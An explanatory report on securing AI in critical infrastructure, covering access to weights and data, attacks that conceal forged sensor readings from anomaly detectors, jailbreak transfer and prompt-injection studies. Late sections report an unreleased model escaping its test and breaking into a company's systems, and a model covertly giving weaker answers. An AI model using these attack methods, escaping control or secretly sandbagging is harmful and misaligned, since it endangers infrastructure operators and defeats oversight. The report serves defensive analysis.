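# Security of AI systems in critical infrastructure: access to models, data and code, and isolation

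## AI in critical infrastructure and the ways access to it can be arranged

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would quickly endanger public health, safety or the economy, such as power grids, water works, railways and nuclear plants. An operator is the organisation that runs such a system and is responsible for its safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that operators had used AI tools for prediction and anomaly detection for years in cyber defence and business work, but that generative AI was new. An operator that adds AI has to decide who may see or change the model, its training data and the code around it, and whether the system has any outside connection. Those choices determine what outside parties can do to the system. These parties include attackers, suppliers, governments, and the people who contribute data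 or maintain code.

Unlike an ordinary office network, critical infrastructure uses operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. In a typical plant, sensors send readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that also sends commands to the machinery. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many PLCs and shows them to staff.

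Safety and security need to be distinguished more carefully in OT than in office IT, because OT controls physical equipment. Safety means freedom from physical harm caused by the system, and security means protection of the system against deliberate interference. If a model drifts out of date and lets a tank overflow, that is a safety failure without an attacker. The theft of archived sensor readings is a security failure, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. A forged tank level that leads to an overflow is both. The distinction is less clear between "AI safety" and "AI security". Participants in the CSET workshop, for example, described organisations that were unsure how to apply the US government's AI risk framework alongside its cybersecurity framework.

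*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025 by nine government agencies from seven countries. The US agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The others are the national cybersecurity bodies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents (software that can take actions by itself), though operators may also apply it to older statistical and rule-based automation. It sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the OT setting needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. NSA (2025) summarises part of this advice as integrating AI only where clear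 benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies state in a disclaimer that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty.

### Where operators use AI now

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners used the model to assign typical AI applications to these levels.

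| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (archives of process data), site management systems | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to staff |
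| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflows, analysis of combined OT and IT data |

Small predictive models sit near the process at levels 0 to 3, while language models sit mostly in the business networks above, perhaps working on data exported from below. The predictive models can be very small and very local. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) proposes a design in which every pressure sensor has its own pair of detectors, which read only that sensor and exchange nothing with the detectors at other sensors.

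Recent trade reporting fits the lower half of the table well. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reported savings of $20 million from better dispatch (choosing which power plants run when) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Poor record-keeping holds back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, what actions followed and why.

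The upper half of the table is less settled because language models are being brought closer to the control room. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Several research groups have also built assistants for control-room staff. CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An assistant that only advises is formally within this limit, but how far it stays there in practice depends on how often a tired shift engineer overrules it.

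### Two running examples: a detector and an assistant

A water utility might train a small model on its own sensor readings to detect when something is wrong. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested such a detector on data from a simulated water network. Every 15 minutes, the detector receives 43 values: seven tank levels, twelve pressures, and twenty-four readings of flow and on/off status from the pumps and a valve.

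The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Because it trains only on normal operation, it copies normal readings accurately and unusual ones badly. Write r₁ to rₙ for the readings and v₁ to vₙ for the network's copies of them. The detector computes the average squared error

ε = (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

and compares it with a threshold, set so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below it. If the error, averaged over the last three quarters of an hour, exceeds the threshold, the output is "under attack"; otherwise it is "safe". The method needs no recorded attacks to learn from, which suits utilities, since few have any and nobody wants to damage a plant to collect some.

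The detector is useful but far from perfect. Erba and colleagues measured its recall, the share of readings taken during attacks that it flags, at 0.60. It therefore missed four in ten of those readings, even before any attacker had tried to hide. It also flagged about 1% of normal readings, or roughly one a day, since readings are taken every 15 minutes.

Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) note in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* that an undetected anomaly in a water network may lead to water loss, a stop in service or contamination. False alarms can cause needless shutdowns, and they make staff less attentive to real alarms.

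The other example is a control-room assistant built on a large language model. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes one that works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a computer model of the network fed with real measurements. Staff type questions in ordinary language. The language model chooses an analysis tool, such as a power-flow simulation, and fills in its settings. Conventional software does the calculation, and the assistant returns the answer in words and figures. Some tools only compute, but others can change the state of the system, send notifications or start an outside process, and in this design those need a person's approval first.

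Mylonas and colleagues worry about invented numbers, uncontrolled use of tools, and answers that nobody can trace back to a source. An invented figure for a power line's spare capacity could lead staff to overload the line. An unwanted tool call could cause an action that no member of staff had decided on. The legal stakes also differ from those of an office chatbot, since the EU's AI Act classes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk.

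The two examples differ in scale, and the larger one makes a utility depend on outsiders. Erba and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, so a utility can build its own detector from scratch. No one builds the assistant from scratch, because modern language models learn from trillions of words and word-pieces, and grid data are smaller by orders of magnitude. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) therefore adapts an existing model, whose original weights came from another developer. The adapted model reads a compact description of a grid situation and returns a list of actions in a restricted format, which ordinary grid software can check before anyone acts on it.

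### The parts of an AI system, and who can read or change them

An AI system consists of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does), the training data, the code for training and running the model, and the interface through which it receives inputs and returns outputs. Decisions about access need to specify which part they cover and whether they grant read access (the ability to see it), write access (the ability to change it), or both. Different people often hold the two kinds of access.

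Security researchers make a similar distinction. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev listed the capabilities an attacker might have as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. The institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities under separate headings.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read them, but publication does not give anyone write access to the operator's copy. Someone who downloads the model and alters it changes only their own file. Write access to the weights in use requires the ability to replace the operator's file. The parties who can do this are normally the operator, a supplier who delivers updates, and any attacker who gets into the server that stores the file.

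More people can alter training data than operators may expect. For the detector, anyone able to falsify a sensor's readings during the months of data collection has write access to the data, even without access to the utility's computers. For the assistant, anyone whose text ends up in the language model's training data has write access too. Read access also matters, because pressures and flow rates reveal how a plant behaves. CISA and its partners point out that such short-lived data may persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them, so sharing the model's weights can also disclose a little of the data.

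Most machine-learning code is public, so anyone can read it. Its maintainers have indirect write access to the code an operator runs, because their changes arrive with the next upgrade. This applies even to systems built in-house. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested ran on Keras and TensorFlow, which are general-purpose tools.

At the interface, reading means seeing the inputs and outputs, and writing means supplying inputs. Much field equipment is decades old and supports neither authentication nor encryption, so an attacker with a foothold on the utility's network may be able to read the sensor data and send false readings to the detector. The assistant takes in measurement data from its tools as well as typed text, so anyone who can tamper with those data can write to the assistant. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can in principle read every question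 that control room staff ask. A foreign supplier may have to comply with directions from its own government, which may give that government the same access.

### From hosted models to models built in-house

Suppliers and developers combine these permissions in a handful of standard arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who can read the weights | Who can change the copy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
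| Hosted closed model | Supplier's computers, over a network | Supplier | Supplier |
| Locally installed closed model | Operator's premises, under licence | Supplier; the operator holds the files, often without the right or means to inspect them | Supplier, through updates that the operator installs |
| Open-weight model | Wherever the operator chooses | Anyone | Operator |
| Fully open model | Wherever the operator chooses | Anyone, together with the training code and the data, or enough about the data to rebuild the model | Operator |
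| Model built in-house | Operator's premises | Operator | Operator |

The table assumes that nobody has broken in and that the operator runs the open models itself. If the operator instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host sees the traffic and controls the running copy, much as the supplier of a closed model would.

CISA and its partners divide the options by whether the operator buys the system ready-made, builds it, or has a vendor tailor an existing one. They write that building in-house gives complete control over design and implementation, but this slightly overstates the operator's control, because almost every model relies on outside code. Tailoring produces systems that mix public and private parts. For example, an assistant adapted from an open-weight model has private final weights, but outsiders know the model approximately because the original weights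 are public.

Apart from secrecy, running one's own copy of a model has the advantage of protecting against unexpected updates, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) mentions. This matters to an operator who has just spent months testing one version. The same proceedings also show how imprecise the vocabulary is. The participants chose to write "open" instead of "open source" because the developers of many of the models they had in mind publish only part of what went into them.

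### What "open" means

Each component of an AI system can be open or restricted separately. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, gives the example of a model whose weights are closed but whose code for running it is open. Another developer may share the weights but provide little documentation or attach a restrictive licence. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and an operator learns little from a supplier's description of a system as "open".

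The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. An AI system meets the definition only if anyone is free to use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release not only the weights but also the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

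The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data they can legally pass on, and must say where to find data that are publicly viewable or obtainable, including for a fee. They must also describe any data they cannot share. For medical records, the description must be detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. By analogy, a water utility could publish its detector and training code but keep its sensor archive private, and a neighbouring utility could rebuild the detector using its own readings.

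Some critics want all the training data released, arguing that anything less weakens reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Both can be right, since they care about different uses. A description of the data is enough to rebuild a similar system, but an infrastructure operator may well want to search the original data for records that an attacker planted, which a description doesn't allow.

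Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or their legal terms, and BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. These models are now old and the results were not certifications, but they show that several well-known downloadable models did not meet the definition. The definition also sets no requirements on safety or risk, so a model that meets it can still be unfit for a control room.

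### A notation for what an attacker knows

Researchers compare these arrangements from an attacker's point of view using the notation in *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017). It represents an attacker's knowledge as four items, (D, X, f, w), each of which an operator or supplier may publish or withhold.

- **D** is the training data. For the detector, that is the archive of normal sensor readings. For the assistant, it is the vast text collection behind the language model plus any grid examples added later.
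- **X** is the set of input features, meaning what the model looks at. The utility's list of 43 signals is X, and it may be sitting in an engineering document that several contractors have seen.
- **f** is the learning algorithm, including the type of model and the quantity that training minimises. Published training code gives it away. Published weights reveal part of it, since nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture.
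- **w** stands for the trained weights. In the detector's case an attacker would want the alarm threshold along with them.

A hat over a letter marks partial knowledge or an estimate. A white-box attacker knows the training data, features, algorithm and weights, written (D, X, f, w). A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the data or weights, written (D̂, X, f, ŵ), and so gathers similar data and trains a surrogate model that imitates the hidden one. A black-box attacker has only the inputs and outputs to work with. Biggio and Roli write this case as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with hats instead of blanks, because anyone who knows what a system is for can guess a good deal about its inputs and training data. An attacker therefore still has some knowledge even when all four items are withheld.

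With an open-weight model, an attacker has the parameters w and much of the learning algorithm f, while the training data D stays mostly hidden. With a fully open model, the attacker can have all of these and the feature set X. If a model is built in-house and kept private, the attacker may have only estimates of all four, though some of these can be close. For example, an eavesdropper on the sensor network can collect a decent approximation of the training data, D̂, within weeks.

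The four letters describe only what an attacker knows, not what the attacker can change. Erba and colleagues found that they had to add this for industrial systems, so they split access to X into reading and writing. An attacker who has taken over the SCADA system can read and falsify all sensor readings. One with a wiretap may read them all but falsify only those from a single substation, and one who has broken into only that substation cannot read or falsify any from outside it.

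They also changed the black-box case. Usually, a black-box attacker queries the model repeatedly and learns from its replies. Their attacker gets no queries, because every probe of a working detector in a water plant risks setting off the alarm. The assistant lacks this protection if it runs on a commercially hosted model, because an attacker can open an account with the same supplier and practise on the same model for as long as the supplier allows it.

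## How knowledge of the model and its data helps an attacker

Knowing a model's weights helps an attacker fool it. In experiments on water and power systems, though, attackers often did nearly as well using other information instead, such as a day of sensor readings or a log of old alarms. How much an operator gains by keeping the weights secret therefore depends on what else the attacker can see and change.

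### Why weights help, and what can replace them

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient, a list with one slope per input that gives how fast the output changes when that input changes a little. In the water utility's detector, the output that matters is the error ε. If an attacker changes the readings r₁ to rₙ by small amounts δ₁ to δₙ, the error changes by roughly

Δε ≈ Σ (∂ε/∂rᵢ) · δᵢ

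An attacker can use the gradient of the model's error to tell which readings matter and which way to change each one. Changes to the 43 readings that follow the gradient add up, while random changes mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore bring the error below the alarm threshold with changes too small for staff to notice in any single reading.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the model's gradient in two ways. One is to query the model repeatedly with slightly different inputs and compare the outputs, which can take hundreds of queries for a single forged reading. The other is to train a surrogate model on similar data and use its gradient instead. If the resulting attack also works on the real model, researchers say that it "transfers". Attacks often transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up the same regularities, but the attacker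 can't be sure in advance how closely the surrogate matches the real model.

### Two water systems

Erba and colleagues compared attackers with and without knowledge of the detector. Each attacker had already disturbed the physical process and wanted to falsify the readings so that the detector would miss the disturbance. Besides the simulated network, the team used data from a water-distribution testbed in Singapore, a small real plant whose 82 sensors report every second. The testbed data covered 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks. Before any concealment, the detector's recall was 0.68 on the testbed and 0.60 on the simulated network.

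The white-box attacker could test readings against the detector's internals before sending them. It used trial and error rather than gradients, so a stronger white-box attack may exist. The black-box attacker knew only the general type of detector, and trained a separate neural network on intercepted normal readings to make abnormal ones look normal. A third attacker, used as a baseline, knew nothing about the detector and replayed readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day.

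| Readings the attacker could falsify | Recall after replay | After white-box attack | After black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network: all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated network: 4, chosen for effect | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Simulated network: those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Testbed: all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Testbed: 4, chosen for effect | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
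| Testbed: those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On the simulated network, an attacker who controlled every reading gained nothing from knowing the model. This is probably because the detector's weights mostly encode facts about the plant, such as how tank levels follow the pumps, and anyone who records the same signals can learn those facts too. On the testbed, knowing the weights did help. The white-box attacker cut recall to 0.07, while the black-box attacker cut it only to 0.31.

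Replaying old readings worked as well or better without a model, but the attacker had to replay nearly all of them. When the attacker replayed only 25 of the 43 readings on the simulated network, the detector's recall rose to 0.94, because the old values from some sensors contradicted the live values from others. The two more elaborate attacks avoided such contradictions. When attackers could alter readings from only four sensors, or only from one controller's sensors, the white-box attacker generally did better than both attackers who lacked knowledge of the detector. All three did about equally well with one controller's sensors on the simulated network.

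The black-box attacker also needed little data. On the testbed, 5% of the normal data (about 16 hours) was enough to bring recall well below 0.68. Erba and colleagues report 0.24 in their main text and 0.50 in an appendix. On the simulated network, 5% of a year's readings brought recall down to 0.22. Hiding the detector's design didn't help much either. Readings forged without reference to a particular detector also fooled two other detectors with different architectures, cutting recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18.

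The team then ran the detector live on the testbed. It caught four of five unconcealed process manipulations, but none when the team falsified the readings with either method. However, the detector had no protection against forged data, and the attacker needed access to the plant's network. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent this kind of attack, though it would somewhat disrupt normal operation.

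### Detectors that seem robust because the attack was weak

An attack developed on a surrogate model may fail because the target model is robust or because the surrogate is poor. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can confuse the two. Islam and Shihavuddin tested eight types of detector on public data from a laboratory power system with two generators and four protective relays. They scored each detector by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for attacks and for normal operation. Each F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of cases the detector assigns to a class that belong there. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.50 on these data.

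One detector compared new readings with stored examples using a calculation designed for quantum computers, which Islam and Shihavuddin simulated on ordinary ones. An attack calculated on a surrogate neural network and transferred to this detector lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.52. The detector kept a larger share of its original score than any of the other seven models, so it ranked as the most robust. When Islam and Shihavuddin instead calculated the attack from the detector's own gradient, the score fell to 0.01, meaning it labelled nearly every reading wrongly.

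The difference between 0.52 and 0.01 overstates how much secret weights protect against an attacker who can query the detector. In the same study, a search that saw only the detector's output scores brought the figure down to 0.007, using about 600 queries per reading and no access to the weights. Secrecy had protected the detector against an attack built on one surrogate, but an attacker able to query the detector would not have needed a surrogate.

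The surrogate was also defective at first. It labelled about 97% of readings as attacks and scored below chance, because its software had no setting to correct for the many attack records in the data. Attacks calculated on it did 4.6 times as much damage to a second quantum model as attacks transferred in the opposite direction. With a corrected surrogate the ratio was 0.9, so the higher figure didn't reflect a real difference between the two kinds of model. The transferred attack was still weaker than the white-box one after the correction, and the first quantum detector kept about 74% of its score.

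Detectors built from decision trees can look safe for a different reason. Their output changes in jumps, so the usual white-box attack has no gradient to follow, and an evaluator who tries only that attack will report good results. Under the query search, all three tree-based detectors fell below chance, one from 0.62 to 0.09. Query attacks can also be misleading, as when one that used only the detector's final answer ranked the first quantum detector as the hardest to fool in nine of ten runs, although random noise flipped 45% of that detector's answers. A supplier's claim that a detector "withstood adversarial testing" is therefore of little use to an operator unless the supplier names the attacks and reports the effect of random noise for comparison. The most informative test, an attack built on the detector's own gradient, requires access to the weights.

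These detectors performed so poorly on new recordings that there was little reason to attack them. The dataset contains many near-identical neighbouring records, so when Islam and Shihavuddin split it at random, near-copies of the test records ended up in the training set. Their best detector, which used all 128 signals, scored 0.905 on the random split but only 0.594 on recordings it had not seen. With the signals condensed to eight, as in the attack tests, the tuned models beat chance on unseen recordings by only 0.02 to 0.03.

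The main checks were therefore repeated on two simulated transmission grids, where the best detectors scored 0.988 or more. Grid operators already run a statistical test that compares measurements with the equations of power flow. This test flagged every record that an attacker had altered without regard to physics, and every record with random noise of the same size. An attacker who knew the grid's equations could keep the forged measurements consistent with them, and the test then raised no more alarms than usual. An attacker who also had the detector's gradient cut the quantum detector's score to about 0.25 and a neural network's to 0.30, both below the score of a detector that always gives the same answer.

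The physical constraint weakened transferred attacks more than attacks calculated on the real model. With small perturbations, transferred attacks that obeyed the constraint had only a fifth to a third of the effect of unconstrained ones. With perturbations five times as large, attacks calculated on gradient-based surrogates stopped transferring to tree-based detectors. Keeping the weights secret is therefore more useful when a physics check is in place, because the check hinders an attacker with a surrogate more than one with the real model.

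An attack that transfers poorly can still do harm. On the laboratory data, Islam and Shihavuddin set four full-size detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of normal records, then applied one transferred attack to all of them. Three then flagged 92 to 94% of normal records, while the fourth caught only 1% of the attacks. Operators would see a flood of alarms from the first three and almost none from the fourth.

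### An attack with neither weights nor live queries

Querying a detector in live use risks setting off its alarm. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need such queries. The attacker damages or disconnects power lines, blocks the measurements from that area, and falsifies a few readings at its edge. The control centre's detector, which combines three neural networks, is meant to identify the lines that were hit.

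The attacker knows the local layout of the grid and has recorded nearby measurements and the detector's past outputs by listening in on communication channels. A surrogate trained on these records, with a different architecture from the detector's, agreed with the detector on 88 to 89% of line-by-line decisions. The attacker can change at most nine readings, each by no more than a quarter.

The attack lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.52 on a simulated grid with 30 buses (the nodes where lines meet) and from 0.75 to 0.63 on one with 118. Random changes under the same limits lowered it only to 0.72 and 0.71, respectively, so the surrogate had learned something that helped the attack. Ren and colleagues also compared their attack with two that query the live detector, on both grids and under five limits on the number of falsified readings. Their attack did more damage than both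 of the others in eight of the ten cases.

No attacker in the study had the weights, so we can't tell from it how much they would have added. The attack instead used a log of old detector outputs, which few operators would think of as a secret. Both grids are simulations that use a simplified, linear form of the power-flow equations. The surrogate also learned from examples in which the attacker had already hit lines, and a real grid's logs would contain few of those. As countermeasures, Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the detector's confidence values or reporting them less precisely, authenticating measurements from the buses around a vulnerable area, and checking that the readings obey the power-flow equations.

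### When secret weights protect a detector

Process data help an attacker more than access to the model does if the detector learned normal behaviour from signals that the attacker can record, and the attacker can also falsify many of those signals. The simulated water network is the clearest example. The utility's own detector meets both conditions, so a contractor who leaves with a copy of the sensor archive may be as dangerous as one who leaves with the model's weights.

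Access to the model matters more when the attacker controls only a few inputs, must get past a physics check, or faces a detector whose pattern of decisions other models don't reproduce, as with the quantum detector. In these cases, even small errors in a surrogate model can make the attack fail.

Queries can cancel the benefit. A detector inside a plant is hard to query quietly, but a supplier that sells the same trained detector to fifty utilities has also given anyone who obtains a copy the chance to practise on it undisturbed. A detector that a utility trains on its own readings doesn't have this problem. Keeping its weights private costs almost nothing and removes the easiest attack, so it is worth doing. It is a poor reason, though, to leave the sensor network unauthenticated or the archive open to every contractor. (All of this assumes an attacker who deceives a finished model; one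 who can change the training data has further options.)

### From open-weight language models to closed ones

The control-room assistant is a large language model, so an attacker cannot reconstruct its training data by listening to a sensor network. But if the assistant is built on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the original weights and use the model's gradient to search for a jailbreak, which is wording that makes the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. An operator who chooses a closed model will want to know whether jailbreaks found on an open model also work on the closed one.

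Published success rates for transferred attacks vary widely with the target model. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that attacks found with gradients carried over to GPT-4 in 17% of cases and to GPT-3.5 in 15.5%. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with text optimised on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred attacks succeeded in 44 to 47% of cases on GPT-4.1, but the rate on GPT-5 was low compared with the rates on open models.

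Some of GPT-5's protection came from a separate filter, which in many cases stopped the model after it had begun to write the forbidden answer. An operator that runs a model on its own premises has to supply its own filter.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* and *TAO-Attack* tested old models, so the rates they report are weak evidence about the assistant that a utility would buy today. Jailbreaks are also less of a worry in a control room than an outsider who never talks to the assistant directly, because staff have little reason to trick their own assistant into writing something forbidden.

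### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a document, an email or a log entry, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The attacker needs a way to put text into something the model reads, but does not need the model's weights. In a utility, that material could include a contractor's maintenance report, a supplier's data sheet, or a log that records the user names typed in failed logins.

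*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (one in 200 attempts) for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successes rose steadily as people kept trying. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Outsiders rarely know that much, and the organisers describe their results as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind.

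For prompt injection, an attacker may gain more from a paid account with a robust hosted model than from the weights of a weaker one, although injections that work on the robust model are harder to find. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that worked on GPT-5, a closed model, also worked on other models in 82.5% of cases on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model. These attacks are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate of transfer.

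Simple precautions can considerably reduce the success rate of injections. In *CounterSteer* (2026), injections developed against other models succeeded in 7% of cases when the prompt warned against following embedded instructions, and in 25% without those warnings. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studied assistants that read security logs, found that production-class models now largely resist direct forms of injection.

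Results for industrial documents are less reassuring. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models that produced documents such as inspection reports and maintenance work orders from source material, with malicious instructions inserted into the source documents or the prompts. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 57% of those where the instructions were hidden in a source document, the likelier route for an outsider. Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to 89.7% for a small version of Qwen. All three open-weight models did badly, but they were also small, and none of the attacks used their weights. The evidence is also limited because the test used only five invented documents per task and mostly older models.

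The kind of instruction mattered more than the kind of document. Commands to ignore earlier instructions often failed, and Claude Sonnet resisted all of them. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet, and in 97% of trials across all models when the task was to write maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like the ordinary corrections models routinely receive from honest users.

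Mylonas and colleagues require human approval before their grid assistant takes certain actions, but approval helps only if the person sees what the assistant is about to do. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Staff should therefore approve the exact command and its settings rather than the assistant's summary. False values are harder to catch this way, because the command may look reasonable. If a technician's note gives the wrong pressure limit for a pump, neither the assistant nor the person approving the work order can tell from the note alone that the limit is wrong. The operator needs a second record to compare it with, such as the manufacturer's specification.

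## What a supplier can still do to a model in use

The supplier of an AI model can change how a system behaves without breaking into it, because a contract, licence or network connection usually gives the supplier some control. The supplier must also obey the government of the country it operates from. Either the supplier or that government could cause trouble in a control room without bad intentions. An operator should therefore work out what each could do, which depends mostly on who holds the copy of the model in use.

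| What the supplier might do | Hosted closed model | Locally installed closed model | Open-weight model run by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model without notice | Yes, at any time | Only through an update that the operator installs, or through remote access | No |
| Retire a version | Yes | Can stop supporting it; the installed copy normally keeps running | Can stop supporting it; the copy keeps running |
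| Refuse certain requests | Yes, and can change the rules daily | Yes, by rules fixed in the installed version | Only through habits set in training, which the operator can alter |
| Collect prompts and process data | Yes | Only if the software reports back or support staff connect | No |
| Maintain the system remotely | Yes, on its own computers | If the contract and the network allow it | No |
| End the service | Yes, at once | Can withhold updates, or a licence key if the software needs one | Cannot recall the copy; can withhold later versions |

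The last column describes the model's developer. A hosting company, or an equipment maker that builds an open-weight model into a device, has powers much like those in the first two columns.

### Changes, refusals and data collection

A supplier can alter a hosted model, or the filters around it, without customers noticing. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At launch the model gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users could not see when this happened. Anthropic reversed the policy two days later. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology firm, reported on its blog that flagged requests now went openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the programming interface returned a machine-readable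 reason for the refusal. Grid staff are unlikely to need to ask how to build an AI model, but a supplier could apply the same mechanism to any subject.

Rerouting matters even when the supplier does it openly, because an operator that has tested only one model will sometimes get answers from another. Fortune (2026) reported an early figure from Anthropic that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable, so an older model may have supplied some of the answers in up to 5% of sessions. The control-room assistant's software should check for the refusal code and alert staff when it appears, and the operator should test the older model too.

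When a supplier retires a version, the operator faces a similar problem on a longer timescale. It has to test the successor by a date the supplier picks, or do without a model. An operator with a local copy can keep running the old version until its tests are finished, but that version will still have any flaws the supplier has stopped repairing.

Refusals are most troublesome during an emergency. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of a company that sells security products and network equipment, describes a case from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards in a test, escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud-hosted language model refused to do the forensic work, and staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A control-room assistant might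 also refuse if staff asked it, during an intrusion, which commands could open a particular breaker from outside, because an attacker could ask the same question.

A supplier that hosts a model also sees what the operator's staff type into it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data compulsory so that its staff could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A month of a grid operator's questions about overloaded lines and failed equipment would give a fairly good picture of the network's weak points. CISA and its partners advise operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with models where they can, especially models that outside parties host.

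### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A government order can end a hosted service quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026 and had to disable Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. American customers lost access too because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

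The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, the order deprived customers of a service but took little capability away from attackers.

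A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it for anything vital. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more to infrastructure. Anthropic had supplied it to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and an earlier version had gone to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, to help them find and repair flaws. None of these reports describes a plant or grid that ran into difficulty.

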